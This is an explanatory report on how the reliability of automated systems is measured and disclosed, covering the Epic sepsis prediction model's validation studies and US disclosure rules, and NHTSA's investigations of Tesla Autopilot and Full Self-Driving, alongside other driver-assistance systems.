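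### The developer's figures and the Michigan study

Epic described the model's accuracy by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on studies at three sites.

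In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis either by federal surveillance criteria or by diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. The model's AUROC was 0.63. The following table is based on their counts, with alerts at a score of 6 or higher.

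| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, was 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who did not set off an alert, was 83%. The model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, and 12% of those involved sepsis. If the hospital had flagged the same number of patients at random, it would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, and 7% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis.

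An AUROC does not determine what share of cases a model identifies, because that share also depends on the threshold, but the two are easy to confuse. In the study, the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and identified only 33% of sepsis cases at the threshold used. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* treated the AUROC as the share of cases identified, reporting that the model identifies people at risk of sepsis 63 percent of the time, compared with the 76 to 83 percent on Epic's information sheet. A manager who read the developer's 0.76 to 0.83 the same way would expect the alert to catch more than three-quarters of sepsis cases.

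An alert also has to add something to what the staff already know. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These patients made up 7% of all sepsis cases, and there was about one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

### Why the two sets of figures differed

One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, disagreed with Epic over what counted as sepsis and when it began, but did not accuse the company of a faulty analysis. Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals assign differently and which do not show when a patient became ill. A model can be good at identifying patients the hospital will eventually bill for sepsis and still give little warning.

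The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which may have made this worse. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. If the score rises after the order, it will match the final diagnosis without giving the doctor new information.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the first of Epic's two replies was that the Michigan researchers had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alerts. Lowering a threshold does have that effect, but it does not explain the low AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it missed at a threshold of 6.

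The second reply cited a study of about 11,500 patients that associated the tool with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. This result matters more because the purpose of the alert is to reduce deaths. However, the researchers compared patients before and after the hospital switched the alerts on, so other improvements in care over the same period could have contributed. They also identified sepsis by diagnosis codes. The model had a sensitivity of 86% and a positive predictive value of 34% under that definition, with a threshold of 5. The definition may explain part of the large gap between these results and Michigan's.

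### What an alert means at different base rates

Michigan's 12% applies to Michigan's patients. To see how the positive predictive value changes with the base rate, let *b* be the share of patients who develop sepsis:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *b*) ÷ (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

With a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, a thousand hospitalisations would produce these alerts:

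| Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 13 | 4% |
| 7% | 23 | 158 | 47 | 13% |
| 20% | 66 | 136 | 134 | 33% |

(The 13% at a base rate of 7% is slightly above the 12% in the study because the rate at Michigan was 6.6%.)

The number of alerts hardly changes with the base rate. A nurse would see about 173 alerts per thousand patients on a ward with a 2% base rate, and about 202 on a ward with a 20% base rate. Nurses could not tell from the number of alerts that only one in 25 is true on the first ward, compared with one in three on the second. If a bedside check takes ten minutes, finding one case takes about 80 minutes of checking at a 7% base rate and more than four hours at 2%.

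The absence of an alert is even less informative than an alert. At Michigan, 95% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients. The absence of an alert lowered a patient's risk only from 6.6% to 5.4%, so a nurse who took it as an all-clear would be over-relying on the model.

### How false alerts affect the response to true ones

Staff who receive many false alerts may start to dismiss alerts or answer them late, which is called alert fatigue. True and false alerts look the same when they arrive, so a habit of dismissing alerts affects both. When seven in eight alerts are false, a nurse who dismisses one will usually find that no harm follows, which reinforces the habit.

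When staff ignore some alerts, the model prompts action in fewer sepsis cases than it detects. If staff responded to a random half of the alerts, a model with a sensitivity of 33% would prompt action in only about 17% of sepsis cases. If they responded to a random one in eight, roughly the share of alerts that are correct, it would prompt action in about 4%. These figures describe only the alert's contribution, because staff still find many patients without it.

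These are illustrations, and real staff do not dismiss alerts at random. Wong and colleagues assessed alert fatigue by comparing the value of different alerting strategies. The comparison measures how much work the alerts would create, but not how often a nurse ignores a true alert after seeing fifty false ones.

Hospitals can reduce the burden of alerts by raising the alert threshold, but they then miss more cases. Aquino cites an Epic report in which the positive predictive value was 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts for the same patient for some hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

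Another option is a quick second check before anyone calls a doctor. Suppose a nurse reviews each alert, passing on 80% of the true ones and stopping 80% of the false ones. At a 7% base rate, the 181 alerts per thousand patients become about 50, and 37% of those are right. The nurse also stops some true alerts, so the share of sepsis cases that reach a doctor through the alert falls from 33% to 26%.

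### Results from other hospitals

The base-rate calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to another, but researchers have since found that they do not. In 2023 Lyons and colleagues published a study of the model covering more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

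This works against the effect of the base rate, so a manager cannot correct another hospital's figures by adjusting only for the local base rate.

The systematic review combined three studies, including that one, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means that almost all of the variation between results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

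At two emergency departments in Houston, the main problem was the timing of the alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits, 4.9% of which had an alert. Patients had sepsis in 31% of the visits with an alert, a better rate than Michigan's. But when the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, the positive predictive value was 7.6% and the sensitivity 14.7%. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half of the alerts gave no advance notice.

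### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it and that more than 100 still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting when each system switched to the new version of the model. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

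| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate among patients evaluated | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model performed better than the old one at every site and every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, the old model's positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. It caught cases a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the site.

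Performance still varied between sites. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth's alerts were right more often. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's positive predictive value would have been about 6% instead of 20%. The thresholds do not transfer between hospitals either. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could catch far fewer than 60% of its cases if its patients resembled Michigan's.

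The 60% figure also omits some patients with sepsis. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the results of a complete blood count are available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Of every 100 patients with sepsis there, the evaluation included about 70, and the model caught about 42 of those 70.

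All four systems had tuned the model on their own patients first, so the results may not apply to a hospital that installs it untuned. The study was also not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

The figures in the table count each hospital stay once, based on whether the patient's score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a nurse could get many alerts about one patient. When Wong and colleagues counted each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, the positive predictive value was 3% to 5%. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case they caught, unless the hospital silenced some of them.

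Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found the same gap in 31,951 other hospitalisations. The new version had an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they used every score. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%.

A manager who wants to put high-risk patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay can use the per-patient figures. To decide whether nurses should stop other work to respond to an alert, the manager needs the per-alert figures, calculated with the silencing rule that the hospital will use. Someone who sees only the per-patient figure will underestimate how often false alarms will interrupt nurses.

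### The Model Facts label

One response to such misunderstandings is a standard label. In 2020 Sendak and colleagues at Duke University, whose hospital had its own sepsis model, proposed a one-page sheet called Model Facts for clinicians who use a machine learning model but did not build it. The table shows each part of the label filled in for the second Epic model at Michigan. The entries come from the four-site study, except for the one under uses and directions, which is only an illustration.

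| Part of the label | What belongs there | Epic's second version at Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Model name, site, version and dates | Epic Sepsis Model, version 2, tuned on Michigan's past patients |
| Summary | What the model predicts and who developed it | An adult patient's risk of sepsis; Epic Systems |
| Mechanism | Output, patients covered, timing, inputs, training data and type of model | A score from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes, for emergency and hospitalised patients; gradient-boosted trees |
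| Validation and performance | Base rate, discrimination and error rates, with the place and date of each test | Base rate 4.1%; AUROC 0.82; at a threshold of 14, 60% sensitivity and 13% positive predictive value; November 2024 to March 2025 |
| Uses and directions | Who should use the output, and for what decision | A prompt for a nurse to examine the patient, not a diagnosis |
| Warnings | Known risks, unsuitable settings and reasons to stop using the model | No reliable score in the first hour without a blood count |
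| Other information | Definition of the outcome, publications and a contact | Sepsis-3 clinical criteria; the published validation |

Such a label contains nearly everything a reliability statement needs. But performance at one site is a poor guide to performance at another, as the four-site results show. If Epic filled in one label for all its customers, the label would have to give a range, and a nurse could not tell where in that range their own hospital fell. The label is also a voluntary template, so developers or hospitals must choose to complete it and keep it up to date.

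### Disclosure by law

The US government went further and required disclosure. ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software, finalised a rule known as HTI-1 in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered:

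- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and intended patients
- its known risks and limits
- the data from which it learned
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to practise risk management for these tools.

The requirement lasted about two years. In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop it, and on October 28, 2026, it published the final rule, HTI-5. According to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026 and removes both the source attributes and the risk management duties. ONC gave up many of its other proposed cuts after public comment, but not this one.

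In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, separately issued draft guidance on labelling. It recommends telling users that a device contains AI, what its inputs and outputs are, how well it performed in testing and what its known limitations are. One suggested format is a model card, a short structured summary much like Model Facts. The guidance covers only software that counts as a medical device, and as a draft it is not binding. It therefore does not replace HTI-1, which applied to predictive tools in certified record software whether or not they were medical devices.

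### The arguments over HTI-1

ONC justified repeal by arguing that the disclosures had taken up developers' time and done little for patients. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In the final rule, ONC added that, according to developers, most clinical users did not engage with the information. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save more than $1.5 billion, but that estimate includes many changes unrelated to AI.

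The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement as it stood, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. Other hospital and clinician commenters argued that without standard disclosures the work of vetting AI would shift to them, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, but each will have to negotiate for it.

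The claim that clinicians ignored the disclosures is the only evidence either side offered about how people used them, and it is weak support for repeal. It came from the companies that had to pay for the disclosures, and the requirement had been in force for less than two years. The disclosures were also meant for a narrower audience than clinicians in general. Healthcare Dive reported when ONC finalised HTI-1 that developers were to give access to a limited set of identified users. Whoever decides whether to buy a model, where to run it and at what threshold has good reason to read 31 items about its history, while a nurse with a patient to examine has none. A low reading rate among clinicians does not show whether the people making those decisions read the disclosures.

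Supporters of disclosure have not shown that it led to better decisions. Researchers could test whether hospitals that received full disclosures chose different tools, wards or thresholds from hospitals that did not. They could also test whether a single line, such as "about one in eight of these alerts is right on this ward", changes how nurses respond to true and false alerts. The laboratory experiments on behaviour descriptions suggest that such a line helps most when people can rely on better judgment of their own, as experienced nurses often can.

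Disclosure would not have prevented the original problem either. Epic had disclosed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and its critics did not dispute the analysis behind it. Epic's definition of sepsis could have alerted a careful manager, but the manager would have had to test the model on local patients to learn how much the definition mattered.

### What local validation adds

Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients, and note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. In the simplest version, the hospital runs the model for some months, recording its scores but sending no alerts. Staff then identify which patients had sepsis, and when, using a definition that the hospital's clinicians accept. They can then calculate the sensitivity, the positive predictive value and the number of alerts per shift at each threshold.

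Running the model silently matters because alerts can distort the test. The usual criteria count a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so make the model appear correct. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not avoid this problem because they already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, which suggests that the distortion was small.

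A small hospital may struggle to collect enough sepsis cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points, it needs roughly 92 patients with sepsis. That takes about 1,300 hospitalisations if sepsis occurs in 7% of them, but about 4,600 if it occurs in 2%. The hospital could pool its results with those of similar hospitals, but it would have to choose them carefully, given the differences between the four sites.

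A manager can also use local figures to judge which decisions the alert can support. At Michigan, the new version's alerts at 60% sensitivity are right for about one flagged patient in eight, which may justify a quick look by a nurse but not a course of antibiotics. The manager would need to repeat the test after each model update and any change in the patients the hospital treats. The test would measure only how often the alerts are right. To learn whether they help patients, the hospital would have to compare treatment times and deaths with and without them, ideally by choosing at random which wards or patients get the alerts first.

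## Driver assistance and the conditions it is built for

A hospital manager can set an alert's threshold from measured error rates, but drivers seldom get an error rate for the functions that steer and brake their cars. They get a list of conditions in which each function is meant to work, and often have to judge whether the road ahead meets those conditions.

### How engineers draw the boundary

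This list is the operational design domain, a term that the engineering association SAE International defines in its standard J3016. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), it can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and can require certain road features to be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that stays within a fixed area and runs only in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

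ISO 34503, an international standard, provides a common format for such lists. It sorts conditions into scenery (roads and junctions), environment (weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the car's own speed). According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers must then show that the car drives safely in the listed conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and responds by handing control to a driver or reaching a safe state. Developers who cannot show this may have to narrow the list.

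Suppose a developer analyses one hazard for an invented motorway function, a stationary vehicle in the lane. A car travelling at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

In dry weather, tests show that the cameras reliably detect a stationary vehicle from 90 metres, the system reacts in half a second and the car brakes at 6 m/s². It can then stop in time from 108 km/h. In rain, detection falls to 60 metres and braking to 4 m/s², which reduces the safe speed to 72 km/h. In fog, the cameras detect the vehicle from only 25 metres and the safe speed is about 52 km/h. That is too slow for a motorway, so the developer excludes fog. After similar work on other hazards, the list might look like this:

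| Condition | Permitted | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Motorway with a central barrier, no roadworks | Map and satellite position |
| Speed | Up to 108 km/h, or 72 km/h in rain | Speedometer and rain sensor |
| Weather | No fog, snow or ice | Cameras and thermometer |
| Lane markings | Visible on both sides | Cameras |
| Other road users | No pedestrians, cyclists or crossing traffic | Map and cameras |

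Some of these checks are much weaker than others. A map reliably identifies a motorway but may not include this morning's roadworks, and fog impairs the same cameras that have to detect it.

The list of operating conditions describes where the system is meant to work reliably, but it gives no error rate. A system that "works in rain at up to 72 km/h" could miss one stationary vehicle in a thousand or one in ten million. The list does determine which tests are relevant because, as the automotive standards body ASAM points out, the scenarios a vehicle may encounter depend on its operating domain.

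### Constant supervision and takeover requests

SAE grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and corrects anything it gets wrong. At level 3, the system does all the driving in the conditions it is built for. The driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the system reaches a safe state without anyone's help.

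iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* explains that the levels describe the roles designers assign, not what people do. A driver who watches a film in a level 2 car still has the role of supervisor.

At level 2, the driver may be the only one to notice that the car is outside the conditions it was built for, but at level 3 the car must detect this early enough for a driver who was looking away to respond. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, if the driver ignores a takeover request, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts an emergency stop. At 108 km/h it travels 300 metres in that time. Cameras with a range of 90 metres cannot detect a stationary vehicle that early, so the system must handle sudden hazards itself. Takeover requests suit limits that the system can predict, such as the end of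 the motorway.

ISO 34503 applies mainly to levels 3 and 4, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. But level 2 systems need clear limits too, because their safety depends on how well people supervise them. Suppose a system needs correcting once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one correction in 1,000. One error then goes uncorrected every million miles. If an improved system needs correcting only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one correction in 50, an error goes uncorrected every 500,000 miles, which is twice as often even though the system is ten times as reliable.

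### NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that it designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions, unless it operated with a separate city-streets feature. The driver had to keep both hands on the wheel and stay attentive. The owner's manual also warned of limitations on other roads and in rain, snow or ice.

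Drivers could still switch Autopilot on in many of those places. After a fatal 2019 crash on a highway with crossing traffic in Delray Beach, Florida, Tesla told federal accident investigators that design-domain limits did not apply to level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened an investigation in August 2021 after eleven collisions between Teslas and vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes the sixteen such crashes the agency had examined by June 2022. In the crashes with video, the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

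All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, so a driver could have followed the manual's advice about roads and still crashed. Most drivers also seemed to satisfy the car's attention check, which measured force on the steering wheel, but this was a poor sign that they were watching the road. In all eleven crashes with detailed data, the car had recorded hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact.

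The agency also reviewed 106 crashes of all kinds. In about a quarter of them, the main factor seemed to be that the driver had used the system in conditions the manual warned about.

In investigation EA22002, which closed in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes. It set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data, another driver being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the other 467 fell into three groups.

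| Type of crash | Crashes | What the driver needed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | The hazard ahead |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | That the surface was unsuitable for Autopilot |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | That the car was no longer steering itself |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could estimate for 109 frontal crashes how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and under two seconds in only eight. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

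These percentages cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who looked up in time and braked. The investigation shows a repeated pattern of drivers failing to respond to hazards they had time to see, but not how often drivers using Autopilot stop paying attention or whether they crash more often than they would without it.

NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It inferred those expectations from the crashes, the design of the car and assessments by human-factors specialists. For example, when a driver tried to adjust the car's path, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. In the rival systems that the agency tested, lane centring paused while the driver steered and then resumed on its own.

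NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak attention checks with a system that could operate so widely. But weak checks were common at other carmakers too. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and found 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

### Tesla's crash statistics

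Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis and publishes figures that suggest Autopilot makes driving safer. For the second quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.69 million miles with Autopilot and one per 963,000 miles in Teslas without it. It put the US average at one per 702,000 miles.

The comparison between Teslas with and without Autopilot mixes different roads. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that Autopilot made no difference to safety, and that every Tesla had 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 1.2 on other roads. If 95% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles were on highways, the published figures would be:

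| | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.25 | 4.0 million |
| Without Autopilot | 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 1.2 = 0.90 | 1.1 million |

With these invented rates, Autopilot would appear 3.6 times as safe. Tesla's published ratio is about seven, so the rates would not explain all of it. Without figures for each type of road, a reader cannot tell how much of the rest is due to Autopilot.

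The national comparison is also unreliable because Tesla's figures mostly count crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. If the national average includes crashes in which no airbag deployed, Tesla's cars will look safer than average even if they are not. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because a car may have no mobile signal or lose its antenna in the impact.

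Better statistics would still describe the driver and the system together. A low crash rate may mean that Autopilot rarely makes mistakes or that drivers are good at catching them, and a driver deciding whether to look away needs to know which.

### The recall and whether it worked

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had built for the US market with Autopilot, though it said it did not concur with the safety regulator's analysis. The remedy was a software update. Depending on the car, the update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks on drivers who used it outside controlled-access highways. It did not block Autosteer on unsuitable roads, but drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to the feature.

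NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the update by January 2026. But installing an update does not show that drivers became more attentive. In April 2024, on the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and concerns from preliminary tests. It adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

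When the cabin camera was covered, NHTSA could not find any difference between the updated software and the earlier version in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

The 20 crashes are weaker evidence. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the same three groups in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. Twenty in four and a half months is a much lower rate, but the update reached cars gradually and the agency may not yet have heard of every crash. Still, the update did not eliminate such crashes. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to this inquiry.

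### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced level 2 system, also works on city streets. Its limits depend less on the type of road than on how well its cameras can see. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. A separate program is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

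In March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation into whether this program works. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. Tesla began work on that update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA.

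Nine crashes among millions of cars are not enough to estimate a failure rate, especially since NHTSA suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. But they do show how a live warning can fail when the sensors that should trigger it are impaired.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked which conditions reduce FSD's performance and which of those FSD can and cannot recognise. It also asked how far the cameras can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility, the alert and the moment FSD switches off. Complete answers would provide an operational design domain, with measurements, for a system the public already uses. NHTSA also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which could be used to calculate crash rates.

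Another investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that failed in ordinary conditions, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that NHTSA was examining 62 complaints by December. Many drivers involved in accidents said the car had given them no warning.

It is hard for outsiders to learn much from individual crashes. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified the crashes from federal filings in November 2026, but the public versions are redacted. A system may have been on during a crash without causing it, and without the redacted details readers cannot judge whether the car was in conditions the system was built for.

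### Product names

Many drivers never open the manual, but they know the product's name. NHTSA argued that Tesla's "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, while other makers use words such as "assist" or "team".

For the IIHS study *What's in a Name?* (2020), Teoh surveyed about 2,000 drivers, giving them the names of level 2 systems but no description of what the systems did. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Some people had probably heard of Autopilot before, so its reputation may account for part of the difference. People may also behave differently in a car they own than their survey answers suggest.

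California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) treated the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" as claims about what Tesla's cars could do. SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* reports that Tesla had advertised a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names were misleading and broke state law, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, but the DMV instead gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot".

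Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licences. It had already renamed its other driver-assistance product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla also sued the DMV in February 2026, according to Tech Times' *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026). It argued that it tells buyers several times during a purchase that the cars are not autonomous, and that regulators had not shown that anyone was misled.

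In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that California buyers could not sue as a class over Tesla's self-driving claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the ruling to a lack of proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The court therefore did not decide whether the statement was true.

Tesla's defence assumes that a disclaimer corrects a misleading name. The IIHS survey does not test this, because its respondents saw no disclaimers. The word "Supervised" makes the driver's role clearer, but a driver cannot learn from it that low sun may blind the cameras.

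### Written, shown or enforced

A car maker can convey a driver assistance system's limits by stating them in the manual, showing them on the dashboard while the car is moving, or preventing the system from working outside them.

| Method | What has to go right | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written in the manual | The driver reads the limit, remembers it and recognises the condition | Drivers used Autopilot on wet roads despite the manual |
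| Shown on the dashboard | The car detects the condition and the driver has time to respond | FSD's alerts came too late or not at all |
| Enforced by refusal | The car detects the condition and has a safe way to stop assisting | The system may refuse where it would have worked, or allow use where it fails |

A manual, like the label for clinicians in the sepsis case, works only if people remember it at the right moment. It is best suited to limits the car cannot detect. Refusing to switch the system on suits limits the car can reliably detect beforehand, most clearly the type of road.

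General Motors enforces that limit in Super Cruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. It works only on roads that GM has mapped, and a camera checks whether the driver is looking ahead. If the driver looks away for too long, a light on the steering wheel flashes, the warnings escalate, and the car eventually stops. In October 2025, GM said the mapped network covered about 600,000 miles of road in North America and announced a system for 2028 that would let drivers look away.

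GM also said that drivers had covered 700 million miles with Super Cruise without a reported crash attributed to the system. Taken at face value, that record would put the rate of crashes caused by the system below about one per 230 million miles, at 95% confidence. But the driver of a level 2 car is responsible for catching the system's errors, so almost any crash can be attributed to the driver instead.

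Restricting the roads where a system can be used does not stop people from relying on it too much once it is running. In 2022 Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli of IIHS published *Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving Automation Systems*, a survey of about 600 people. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) users. Super Cruise users may have been more confident partly because theirs was the only one of the three systems designed for hands-free use, and the groups may also have differed in other ways.

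Limiting a system to mapped roads does not remove the hazards on those roads. Ford's BlueCruise also allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways. NHTSA began investigating it in April 2024, after Fords using it hit stationary vehicles in two night-time crashes that killed three people, and escalated the investigation in January 2025. The sixteen emergency-scene crashes involving Teslas also happened on highways, so a map restriction alone would not have prevented them. It would have to be combined with better detection of stationary vehicles or a better check on whether the driver is watching the road.

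Refusing to start is also much easier than stopping safely when conditions change during a trip. A level 2 car that meets sudden fog cannot just stop steering, because the driver may not be ready to take over. It has to warn the driver and slow down while it still can, as a level 3 car would. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin, Texas, in September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Its passengers cannot take over, so Tesla has to keep the car within its limits.

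## Police face recognition and the choice of match threshold

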